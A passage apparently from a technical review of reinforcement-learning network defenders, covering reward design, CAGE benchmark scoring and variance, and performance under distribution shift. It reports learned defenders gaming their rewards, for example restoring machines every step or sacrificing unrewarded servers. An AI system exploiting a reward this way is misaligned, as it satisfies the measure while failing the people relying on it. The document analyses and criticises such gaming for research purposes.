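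The sparse positive agents still restored a machine on two steps out of three, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as under the standard reward. For a factory that depends on that server, the standard reward may well have produced the better defender. Bates and colleagues think more tuning might fix the problem, or that the best way to protect the server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts, a strategy they call untenable in practice. Either way, someone has to decide how much the server matters compared with the rest of the network.

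Their sparse rewards also depended on each episode starting with the network clean or nearly so, which let even an untrained agent collect some reward. They required certainty that no machine was compromised, which only a simulator can provide, so a defender could not keep learning from them on a live network.

### When the attacker moves first

Simulators usually have the attacker and defender take turns, and who moves first affects what the defender learns. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, agents trained on either of the two leading sparse rewards restored a machine on all 100 steps. The sparse positive agents earned the maximum reward of 100 even though the attacker broke in on 90% of steps, because each Restore removed the attacker before the simulator calculated the reward, as in the last column of the invented example. No defender could have kept this attacker out, but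 restoring a machine at every step would be intolerable on a real network.

When the defender moved first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward placed decoys on 99% of steps and hardly ever restored anything. In the version with decoys, this strategy kept the attacker out completely in 23 of the 25 runs on the 50-machine network. Agents trained on the complex dense reward split their actions more evenly, with about 58 decoys and 41 restores per episode.

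Bates and colleagues also trained agents with a random turn order, in which the attacker could sometimes act twice before the defender responded. On the 50-machine network, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 18 compromised machines, up from 0.9 when the attacker always moved first. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 27, and those trained with either dense reward averaged more than 31. Bates and colleagues recommend random ordering as the default test because real attackers don't take turns with defenders.

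### Assets the reward leaves out

A defender has no incentive to protect anything that its reward does not cover. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues tested this in a modified CAGE 2 network of 16 hosts (*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, 2026). They removed three important servers from the reward, which handled logins, the database and the website. A defender trained with PPO scored −588, far better than a defender that only monitored the network, which scored −3,199. But on a separate measure of damage to the three servers, where lower is better, both scored 0.61.

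Adding a training bonus for protecting all three servers cut the damage to 0.01, but the score on the original reward fell to −1,146. On a 46-host network, the same bonus cut damage only from 0.59 to 0.48. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the agent earned the bonus too rarely on the larger network to learn from it.

They also tried leaving the trained policy unchanged and switching to a second, protective policy whenever the attacker hit one of the important servers. This reduced damage on the 46-host network, which had nine such servers, to 0.08. But the defender's score on the original reward fell to −11,206, worse than the −8,343 for monitoring alone. It had protected those nine servers at the expense of the rest of the network.

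### Average reward and rare disasters

Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, which can be high despite rare disasters. Suppose defender A scores −20 in every episode. Defender B scores −10 in 95 episodes out of 100 and −150 in the other five, when the attacker shuts down a critical server. B's average is −17, so training would favour B over A.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the bad cases separately. It is the average result in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

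$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X\le \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the episode's score, and $\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(X)$, the value at risk, is the score that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha$ at 5%, A has a CVaR of −20 and B has −150, so A is much safer. With $\alpha$ at 10%, B's worst ten episodes include five ordinary ones, so its CVaR improves to −80. Choosing $\alpha$ is therefore another judgement about which harms matter.

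*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that tail risk is hard to control because the events that determine CVaR are the rarest in the data. If a disaster happens once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Bates and colleagues used CVaR only to evaluate finished agents. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) used it to train defenders in the CAGE 4 simulator. One team learned only from the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch. It averaged −6,509 in its worst 10% of episodes, compared with −6,226 for a similar team trained in the ordinary way. This is weak evidence against the method, because Silva trained each team only once and gave the CVaR team half as many episodes. Both teams also scored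 far below the published CAGE 4 defenders, such as KEEP, which scores about −194.

Silva had more success limiting Restores directly. With a budget of 50 Restores per episode, every unconstrained learned defender went over in every episode, averaging between 311 and 430. Silva then trained a team with a penalty that rose whenever Restores exceeded the budget, and blocked further Restores once the budget ran out. This team averaged 15.5 Restores and went over in only two of 600 episodes, but it scored −6,992, slightly worse than the −6,792 for doing nothing. A cap outside the policy can enforce such a limit without retraining, but it does not improve the defender's choice among the actions still allowed.

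### Accidental harm from rules and signatures

Hand-written rules can do the same kind of damage. One of Silva's baselines restored a machine after every malicious-process alert and blocked traffic after persistent network alerts. It scored −8,124, also worse than doing nothing.

Automated security products have also disabled legitimate systems in live use. In April 2010, after an update, McAfee's antivirus software misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus and quarantined it on computers running a common version of Windows XP. Many of them restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software crashed while processing new detection data, not because it had misidentified a threat.

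McAfee's failure came from a virus signature, a pattern that identifies known malware, and CrowdStrike's came from a faulty file of detection rules. Neither product used a learned response policy, but both failures show how one error can hit many machines at once, the kind of rare disaster that an average hides. The companies could withdraw the faulty update, although staff still had to repair many machines by hand. A learned policy may have no single faulty rule to withdraw, so its operator might have to return to an older policy or train a new one.

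## What benchmark scores measure

Besides the choice of reward, a published score depends on how the simulator counts actions, on chance, and on which training run produced the policy. All the evidence on this comes from simulators, and most of it concerns CAGE 4.

### From 100 episodes to one number

The organisers of CAGE 4 are a working group from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their guide, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, describes how they score an entry. The defender plays 100 randomised episodes of 500 steps each against the standard scripted attacker. An evaluation script adds up the rewards in each episode and averages the totals:

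$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sum_{t=1}^{500} r_{i,t}$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $i$. The leaderboard gives only this average. On CAGE 2's leaderboard, the organisers also published the random seed and a 95% confidence interval. Each CAGE 2 entry played 1,000 episodes for every combination of attacker and episode length.

As part of their audit of the CAGE 4 procedure, Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP averaged −191.3 over four runs of 100 episodes, against a published −193.7, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.3, against a published −129.5. Both published scores are therefore reproducible. The rest of the audit concerns what the scores mean.

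A defender that did nothing scored −6,593, so both reference defenders avoid at least 97% of that loss. The benchmark clearly separates a working defender from none, but finer rankings are less certain because the top two leaderboard entries, at −113.81 and −118.46, were only 4.65 points apart. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, and H-MARL Expert appeared afterwards. None of the four teams above KEEP released code or trained weights, so there may be better defenders than these two that other researchers cannot run.

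### Where the lost points come from

Most of H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP comes from restoring less often. Each Restore request carries a one-point penalty, which the published reward tables omit. KEEP requests about 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, and the penalties make up 41.4% and 27.3% of their total losses, respectively. On the same 100 starting conditions, the two defenders' scores differed by 50.9 points, of which 40.3 came from Restore penalties.

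Some penalties have nothing to do with what happens on the network. A defender cannot start another action until its current one finishes. If it requests one anyway, the simulator ignores the request without an error message, but still deducts the point if the request was a Restore. The observations that the organisers document do not include whether a defender is busy, so anyone who builds on them has to track this separately.

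KEEP and H-MARL Expert each have a check in their code that prevents useless Restore requests. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, it sent 146 of these requests per episode and its score fell from −136 to −282. The simulator still carried out exactly the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, so the defence itself had not changed. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −287 without its check, which left the two defenders only 4.5 points apart.

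Another part of the loss is beyond any defender's control. Singh and colleagues report that the undefended contractor network accounts for about 60 points per episode on average. If that figure also holds for the audit's runs, about 60 of the 136 points H-MARL Expert lost were unavoidable. Another 37 were penalties for using Restore. That would leave about 40 points for everything else, including users who could not work and attacks on the networks it was defending.

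The evaluation script also takes the reward from the entrant's own wrapper, the code that connects a defender to the simulator, so a wrapper could alter the entrant's score. TTCP reserved the right to remove entries that exploited an unfair advantage, but leaderboard readers cannot check how a wrapper calculated the reward.

### Sampled and greedy choices

A learned policy typically gives each available action a probability. In sampled mode, the defender picks an action at random according to those probabilities. In greedy mode, it always takes the most probable one. If a policy gives Analyse a probability of 0.6 and Restore 0.4, a sampled defender chooses Restore 40% of the time, while a greedy one always chooses Analyse.

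The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of defender. With the same weights and starting conditions, KEEP scored −187 in sampled mode and −552 in greedy mode, plausibly because a greedy defender can get stuck repeating an action that isn't working, while random choice eventually breaks the loop. A security team might prefer greedy mode because it is easier to predict, but KEEP's published score does not reflect how badly it performs in that mode.

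### Whether two scores really differ

A random seed is a starting number that makes a program's random draws repeatable. The CAGE 4 script sets a seed for the simulated network but not for the policy's choices, so the same command can give different scores. In one test of two episodes, it gave −196.5 and then −181.

To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 starting conditions. Results for the same starting condition varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The starting conditions themselves differed in difficulty with a standard deviation of 21.03. The share of the variance due to the policy's own random choices, including the attacker's and users' reactions to them, is therefore

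$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2+21.03^2}=88.9\%$$

The 95% interval for this share runs from 71.6% to 99.8%. The estimate depends heavily on a few episodes, and falls to 72% without the five most variable ones. This variation is partly a property of KEEP, not just a measurement problem. From the same starting point, the same defender sometimes does much worse, and an organisation using it would bear that risk.

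Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the variation but does not remove it. The standard error, which measures how far an average typically lies from its true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{59.39^2+21.03^2}{100}}=6.3$$

If the top two leaderboard entries vary as much as KEEP does, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{6.3^2+6.3^2}$, or 8.9 points. The winner's measured lead is 4.65 points, with a 95% interval from −12.8 to 22.1, so the winner may actually be worse than the runner-up. On the same assumption, each team would have to play about 2,900 episodes to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.65 points.

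The same calculation supports H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP. The gap is 50.9 points with a standard error of about 8, giving an interval from 35 to 67. Chance in the evaluation cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, though most of it comes from Restore charges.

Testing both defenders on the same starting conditions helps only slightly, because the conditions account for 11% of the variance. Even then, two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by up to 14.9 points. In the most uneven pair, one run beat the other in 66 of 100 episodes, which would be a significant difference under a standard statistical test.

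All these calculations assume 100 separate episodes. KEEP's copy of the evaluation script breaks that assumption when it runs episodes in parallel. With 12 workers, it reuses at most 12 distinct episodes, so the result looks more precise than it is. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that came from this parallel mode.

### One training run among many

A standard error of 6.3 points describes one trained policy and doesn't measure how well the training method would do if someone ran it again.

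Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds, after repairing faults in the released training program, which had started every training episode from a single network layout. After 2,000 policy updates, the three versions averaged −317, −219 and −190 over four test runs each, while the released policy averaged −191. The method can match its published score, but two of the three attempts fell short.

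Three training runs are too few to establish the typical result. The best and worst runs were also still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may reflect how quickly each run learned rather than how well it would eventually perform. The spread is still far larger than the variation in testing. If a new method scored −219 in its only training run, nobody could tell whether the method was worse than KEEP or the run was unlucky.

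The length of training can even reverse a comparison. The audit also trained four pairs of KEEP policies, one of each pair with the check for busy defenders and one without. These are the averages when both played with the check on:

| Updates | Trained with the check | Trained without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,211 | −998 |
| 200 | −718 | −864 |
| 400 | −458 | −708 |

The policy trained without the check was ahead in all four pairs after 100 updates, but behind in all four from 200 updates onwards. Researchers who stopped at 100 updates would have recommended the wrong method, at least for training that lasts 400.

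McFadden and colleagues found a similar problem in MiniCAGE. They trained 20 defenders with each of four sets of PPO settings, which differed from the defaults in at most one value. After 2.5 million steps, performance had levelled off for two of the sets but was still improving for the two with a non-default learning rate or discount factor. A comparison at that point favours settings that help defenders learn quickly, even if other settings might lead to better performance later.

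### Figures that look comparable but are not

Two scores for the same benchmark may come from different versions of it. The CAGE 2 organisers fixed two faults in August 2022, after the competition closed. One had made an exploit fail on two workstations, and the other had made the defender's first observation wrongly show a scan of every machine. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) therefore uses a retrained copy of the winning defender as its baseline. Emerson and colleagues later found more faults, including one where the simulator treated a decoy as a different one. A defender that learned to work around such faults may do worse once they are fixed.

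The number after the ± sign can also mean different things in different papers. Singh and colleagues reported H-MARL Expert's score as −129.53 ± 44.60, where 44.60 is the standard deviation across single episodes. Masukawa and colleagues (2026), who built a tool for attacking such defenders, tested the same policy and reported −132.63 ± 0.87, where 0.87 is the standard deviation across the averages of three runs of 500 episodes each. The two average scores are close, but a reader who assumed that both standard deviations measured the same thing would conclude that the second test was about 50 times as precise as the first.

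Some researchers report recovery precision beside the score. It is the share of a defender's recovery actions that were correct:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct recoveries}}{\text{correct recoveries}+\text{mistaken recoveries}}$$

KEEP's precision depends on what counts as a correct Restore. It is 45.6% if the attacker must have been on the machine just before the Restore finished, but 71.6% for the same Restores if an alert need only have named the machine since its last clean-up. Li and colleagues (2026) reported 61% for KEEP and 71% for their own defender, ACDZero, without stating what counted as correct, so readers cannot tell which one recovers machines more accurately.

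Rice and colleagues made a mistake of this kind themselves. At first, they compared each Restore with the state of the machine after the Restore had finished. By then a successful Restore had removed the attacker, so they counted it as an error and calculated KEEP's precision as below 1%.

A table by Qu and colleagues (2026) combines several such differences. Their system uses seven defenders, whereas CAGE 4 specifies five. They compared it with a weaker version of H-MARL that scored −181.6, rather than with H-MARL Expert. They also report about 230 Restores per episode and a score of −146.2, but the penalty for that many Restores would alone put the score below −230. Either the reported score leaves out the penalty, or the runs that produced it used far fewer Restores.

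None of the five published tables of CAGE 4 results in the audit fully identified the policy, the sampling and spread, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. This is partly because the organisers' script does not record the reward at each step or the true state of the network, so researchers who relied on it could not have calculated precision or separated out the Restore penalties. They could still have reported their seeds, whether they sampled actions, and which attacker they used.

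### How common these problems are

These weaknesses extend well beyond CAGE 4. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They selected these from 1,603 papers because they had appeared at leading venues or attracted many citations. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls, agreed on 81.5% of their initial judgements, and settled unclear cases in the paper's favour.

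| Pitfall | Papers with it in full | Papers with it in part | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had converged on a stable policy | 28 | 19 | 71.2% |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68.2% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 66.7% |
| No adequate treatment of partial observability | 20 | 20 | 60.6% |
| Incomplete definition of the decision problem | 4 | 35 | 59.1% |
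| No adequate treatment of changing conditions | 23 | 13 | 54.5% |
| Unclear whether gains came from learning | 15 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Weak case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 43.9% |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 40.9% |
| Incorrect model of the security problem | 17 | 6 | 34.8% |
| Assumptions that real use could not meet | 10 | 9 | 28.8% |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases. Counting only full cases, the average calculated from the table is about three per paper, which is still a lot for a selection of prominent work.

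Partial observability is normal in security, so the reviewers objected only when researchers trained a policy as if it could see everything and gave it no memory of past observations or other way to infer what was hidden. Eight papers acknowledged this problem but did not solve it.

The review by McFadden and colleagues is weaker evidence about network defence specifically. Only seven of its 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defence, while 15 concern intrusion detection and 15 concern inputs designed to fool detectors. The review also excluded systems with several learning agents, so it did not cover defender teams like those in CAGE 4. It reports totals instead of results for each paper, so readers cannot calculate separate rates for the seven cyber-defence papers.

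### What researchers should report

Rice and colleagues propose a checklist of five disclosures for anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score.

| What to state | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| The exact policy file and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy | Two different policies under one name, or scores from different versions of the simulator |
| Sampled or greedy choice, all random seeds, the number of episodes, and what the spread measures | A gap like the 365 points between KEEP's two modes, or a lead smaller than the sampling error |
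| The scoring rule and scenario, including what makes a recovery correct | Precision figures with different definitions, or teams of seven defenders beside teams of five |
| The attacker | A ranking that may not hold against other attackers; both reference defenders lost about six times as much to a harsher one |
| How many Restores the defender requested and how many the simulator carried out | Charges for ignored requests, or a score that leaves the charges out |

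The checklist takes little more than a paragraph to complete and lets a reader judge whether two scores are comparable. It cannot show that a defender's behaviour is sensible or that its training method is reliable.

Researchers have to look beyond the reward to see how a defender behaves. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* draws its advice from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. It recommends recording which machines the attacker hits and how often, where in the network the defender acts, and how the defender divides its time among the possible actions. These measures would expose a defender that earns its reward by locking every account. The paper cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. It also advises testing whether a policy depends on the order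 in which attacker and defender move. McFadden and colleagues found that this order could change scores sharply. The paper's advice is expert judgement about single-defender simulators, and nobody has yet tested whether following it produces defenders that work better on real networks.

Another check is to run a program that chooses actions at random in the same environment. If it scores nearly as well as the trained policy, the policy's score is due to the set of available actions rather than to learning. McFadden and colleagues found that random choices did well when they tested a system that disguises malware. In CAGE 4, comparing the policy with a playbook would be a harder test.

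The workshop guidelines and McFadden and colleagues both recommend several independent training runs, reported with confidence intervals. The review also recommends learning curves, which plot performance during training and would show if a comparison was stopped too early. It sets a minimum of five runs and encourages 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Five runs may be too few to rank similar methods. The scores of the three retrained KEEP policies had a standard deviation of about 66 points. If that spread is typical, the 95% interval around an average of five runs would extend about 83 points either way, wider than the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. With 20 runs it would extend about 31 points. Each KEEP retraining run takes days of computing, so ranking training methods reliably takes far more computing than reliably scoring one finished policy.

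## How defenders perform on networks and attackers they were not trained on

A benchmark score measures a defender under one set of conditions, and an organisation that installs the defender will have others. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use. The attacker, its timing or the network may differ, and the defender must eventually move from the simulator to real machines. A defender that copes with one of these changes may not cope with the others. All the evidence on attackers, timing and networks comes from simulators.

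### A different attacker

McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE against the direct B-line attacker, the slower Meander attacker or a mixture of the two, then tested each defender against both attackers.

| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
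| A mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line specialist lost more than five times as much to Meander as to B-line. McFadden and colleagues report scores, not the defenders' actions, but the attackers' behaviour suggests why. B-line follows nearly the same route every time, so a defender can do well against it by guarding the few machines on that route. Meander attacks many machines that the B-line specialist has rarely had to protect. The Meander specialist probably relied on having time before the servers were attacked, because Meander finishes with the workstations first and B-line does not.

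The defender trained on a mixture of attackers did better than specialists facing an attacker they had not trained on, but worse than each specialist facing its own attacker. Against the mixture, it led the B-line specialist by only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error, and its worst result (−79.2) was no better than the Meander specialist's (−79.0).

This trade-off may be avoidable. King and colleagues trained graph-based defenders on CAGE 2 for 10 million steps. The defender trained against both attackers did slightly better against Meander than the one trained only against Meander.

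A defender trained on two scripted attackers can do worse against a third, even if the third is weaker. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) tested their six CAGE 2 entries against a modified Meander that could attack any machine it knew about, including ones it already controlled. It wasted so many turns that a defender that did nothing lost 18% less to it than to the original, but five of the six learned defenders lost between 11% and 65% more. Unlike the original, the modified Meander returned to machines it had taken and then lost, and the defenders had apparently learned to rely on a cleaned machine staying clean. The additional losses were modest in absolute terms. The best entry's score fell from −19.5 to −26.8, which was still far better than any untrained defender's.

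### Different timing

McFadden and colleagues also changed only the order in which the two sides acted within each step.

| Trained with | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

The defender trained to move first lost four times as much when the attacker moved first. The defender trained to move second scored only about five points worse when it moved first. A likely reason is that the first defender had learned to prevent compromises and the second to repair them. In Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues' agents relied on decoys when they moved first and on Restores when they moved second. If the MiniCAGE defenders learned similar strategies, the one that relied on decoys would have placed them a step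 too late throughout.

The defender that always trained with the attacker first did better on random order than the one that trained on random order, scoring −18.3 against −24.6. The 95% intervals do not overlap.

A defender can also do worse when a familiar attacker slows down. King and colleagues slowed both CAGE 2 attackers, B-line and Meander, by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn. Cardiff University's defender, which won the CAGE 2 competition, had an expert policy for each attacker and a hand-written rule for selecting between them. When Meander slowed down, the rule selected the B-line expert. In the worst case, the defender's loss rose by 1,982%. King and colleagues' own defender used a single policy for both attackers. Its loss halved against the slowed B-line and stayed about the same or fell slightly against the slowed Meander.

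Real intruders pause too, as in the 2025 hand-off described earlier.

### A different network

The first learned defenders for CAGE 2 represented the network as a fixed list of machines. Each machine had its own four bits in the observation, and each output of the neural network stood for one action on one machine. Such a policy ties what it learns to positions in the list, for example that the machine in position seven usually needs a particular decoy. If two machines swap positions, the policy treats each as if it were the other. If someone adds a machine, the observation no longer matches the neural network's input size, so the policy cannot run.

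In 2022, Wolk and colleagues tested defenders on altered versions of the CAGE 2 network without retraining them. Their best entry, which came second in the competition, scored a total of −57 on the original network across the six combinations of attacker and episode length. Its score fell to −166 when four workstations swapped identities and to −172 when two servers did. The servers ran different operating systems, so the decoys the defender had learned to place no longer suited them. The tenth-placed entry did better on the swapped workstations, scoring −95, so the competition ranking was a poor guide to performance on an altered network.

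A third change added new routes from the workstations to the servers, and the best entry's score fell only to −71. Wolk and colleagues consider this change the most realistic of the three, because a security team usually knows which machines it has but may not know every path between them.

#### How a graph removes the fixed list

Later work replaced the list with a graph, in which each machine is a node and each connection a link. A graph neural network starts with a set of features $h_i$ for each machine $i$, such as its alerts, and updates them from the machine's neighbours. In simplified form:

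$$h_i^{\text{new}}=\sigma\left(W\cdot\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}h_j+b\right)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the machine itself and everything linked to it, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After two rounds, each machine's features reflect everything within two links of it. A second function $f_a$ then scores each action $a$ on each machine, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities:

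$$\pi(a,i)=\frac{e^{f_a(h_i)}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{c}e^{f_c(h_j)}}$$

The policy applies the same $W$, $b$ and $f$ to every machine, so nothing fitted in training depends on the number of machines or their order. With four actions per machine, it produces 40 probabilities for ten machines and 44 for eleven, without retraining.

King and colleagues built two defenders of this kind. One assessed each machine using only its neighbourhood, while the other also added a summary of the whole network to each machine's features. KEEP uses the second design in CAGE 4. For comparison, they also built a hybrid that took the graph as input but kept a fixed list of outputs. They trained each defender on one random network in Yawning Titan and tested it on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never took over a machine.

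| Defender | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph input, fixed outputs | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph, neighbourhood only | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph with network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The graph designs did much better than the fixed list on the larger networks, although with ten machines the neighbourhood version barely beat it. King and colleagues then tested the versions trained on 40 machines on networks of other sizes. The version with the network summary stayed close to perfect up to 50 machines, but beyond that its score fell faster than the simpler version's.

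On CAGE 2, shuffling every machine's position in the numbering changed the scores of both graph defenders by less than 2%. The hybrid, which had been the best of the three on the normal network, fell from −57 to −1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random. It had coped well with slowed attackers, but that did not protect it against the change in numbering.

The two graph defenders can run on networks of different sizes, and this flexibility only slightly reduced their performance on the original network, where they scored −60 and −62. Adding or removing a single machine usually made little difference, but both performed poorly when eight new workstations were added to the original 13 machines.

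*Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) also drops the fixed list, but treats the network as a collection of separate entities rather than as a graph. The number of entities can vary.

#### TERLA: choosing the action but not the machine

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes TERLA, a system that compresses the graph into 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network. The policy then chooses among five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a hand-written rule picks the machine. The rule ranks machines with both malicious-process and malicious-connection alerts as most compromised, then those with only a process alert, then those with only a connection alert.

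Dudman and Bull tested TERLA in CAGE 4 over 100 episodes, with a separate policy for each of the five defended areas and then with one policy for all of them.

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 |
| Ordinary PPO with TERLA's training reward | −6,300 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 |
| TERLA, five separate policies | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one shared policy | −2,048 |

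The difference between ordinary PPO and the five separate policies was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared policy was clearly better than both. It learned from all five areas at once, so it gained varied experience faster. Both forms of TERLA acted on 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for ordinary PPO.

These scores are still far below KEEP's, even the −552 it gets in its weaker greedy mode. TERLA cannot block traffic, exchange messages between areas or remember earlier alerts. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the graph and how much from the hand-written targeting rule, which a playbook could use just as easily.

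TERLA did not face an unfamiliar network either. Its shared policy trained in the same five areas that it later defended, although the number of active machines varied between episodes. The result shows that one policy can defend both areas of up to 16 machines and areas of up to 48. TERLA is worth testing on larger networks because it adds up the features of all the machines, and King and colleagues warn that such sums can mislead a policy on networks much bigger than those it trained on. They use averages or maximums instead. Dudman and Bull normalise TERLA's total, which may or may not be enough.

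### How far wider training helps

A policy that can run on any network still needs varied training to make good decisions on new ones. Researchers in the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme trained simulated defenders on 1, 5 or 20 networks and tested them on 20 new ones. Defenders trained on more networks did better. In another project in the programme, defenders trained on one nine-machine network won 93.5% of episodes on a different nine-machine network, compared with 94.4% for defenders trained on that second network. The first group won 88.4% in a provisional test on a 50-machine network.

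Training on every possible network is impractical, so *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) proposes choosing training networks adaptively to cover many layouts and attackers with as few samples as possible.

The CAGE 4 network also changes from episode to episode. According to King and colleagues, the organisers found that the other learned entries' main weakness was trouble adapting to these changes. But the same generator produces the training and test networks, so a good score is evidence of how a defender would perform on other networks of similar size with the same zones. It is little evidence of how the defender would perform at a company with 5,000 machines and a different layout.

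The ability to defend varied networks also does not carry over to different attackers. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both handle CAGE 4's random networks but do far worse against a harsher attacker.

Sometimes a defender lacks information it needs and that more varied training cannot supply. In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) trained defenders in an extended version of Yawning Titan against a ransomware attacker, which tried to control 80% of the network, and a spy, which tried to steal data from one valuable machine. Both attackers learned during training. The defender's sensors caught 60% of attacks and raised false alarms on 10% of harmless activity.

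On simulated networks of 50 machines, the two defenders trained against both attackers won more often on average than defenders trained against only one, but still won only about 17% of episodes. The best result against ransomware was 31%, and no defender beat the spy more than 4.6% of the time. Galinkin and colleagues attribute the low win rates partly to the sensors. Mixed training improved the choice of actions, but a defender that misses four attacks in ten will often act too late or on the wrong machine.

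A set of scripted attackers cannot replace an attacker that adapts to the defender. A defender may also need retraining as real attackers change their methods.

### From simulator to real machines

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how designers turn network events into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. The modelling gap would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly. For example, a defender in a simulator can receive confirmation that a machine is compromised, which no real monitoring tool can reliably provide. Turn order is another example, since a policy that depends on moving first could fail in use as it did in MiniCAGE.

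Training on an emulated network would narrow the first gap, but it is very slow. Wolk and colleagues cite an emulated network where one episode of training an automated attacker took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a million episodes would take between 38 and 57 years on a single copy of the network. Researchers therefore train in a simulator and try to transfer the learned policy. Computing time is not an obstacle after training, because the slowest of Wolk and colleagues' defenders needed 28 milliseconds per decision.

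The UK programme has gone furthest in transferring defenders from simulation to more realistic networks. Its researchers trained agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, which runs virtual machines and physical hardware. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* says that both environments represented a military communications network with two kinds of attacker, and that evaluators scored the defender by how well users could still complete their missions. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* reports that the transfer had some success and took significant engineering effort, but gives no figure for the performance lost.

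A second system from the programme, CAESAR, is meant to reduce the modelling gap by building the simulator around real tools. Frazer-Nash (2024), the consultancy that leads this research, describes a defender that acts through Elastic's agent, a commercial security product, and an attacker that uses Cobalt Strike, which human attackers also use. The simulated actions therefore correspond to real commands.

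The programme has also tested defenders on physical equipment. In one trial, a defender trained in an abstract simulation protected a small test network of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops from a real attack. It blocked specific connections when the attacker installed a control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess passwords, and the researchers judged all three responses suitable. Frazer-Nash (2025) later reported a demonstration on a representative military industrial control system, which runs machinery. These trials show that a learned defender can operate real equipment, but three suitable responses are too few to estimate how often it would make mistakes.

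More detailed measurements exist for attacking agents. Saika, Du and Piplai (*Crossing the Cyber Divide*, 2026) moved attack policies between simulators without retraining. They translated each simulator's observations and actions into a common set of attack stages, and in some tests added a neural network to make observations from the two simulators look alike.

| Method | Wins in the training simulator | Wins in a similar simulator |
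|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation only | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation and neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

With translation alone, the policy won less than half as often as it did in the simulator where it had trained. The neural network narrowed the gap between the two simulators from 52 points to 15, but only because the policy became worse in the training simulator. The network was far more useful in a third simulator with very different observations, where the policy won all 20 episodes with it and none without it.

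Saika and colleagues also compared the mix of action types used by transferred policies with that of a policy running on an emulated network of containers and virtual machines, on a scale where 0 means identical. The transferred policies scored 0.085 and 0.087, but an untranslated policy that never won scored only 0.111, so a small difference is weak evidence that an attack would work. Saika and colleagues leave full emulation results to later work and expect trouble from mismatched software versions, delayed feedback and services that behave unpredictably. A defender would also face delayed feedback and unpredictable services, and would have to avoid disrupting legitimate users.

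Dudman and Bull propose trying TERLA next on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system, where the policy would at first only advise a human operator.

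## How attackers trained against a defender find its weaknesses

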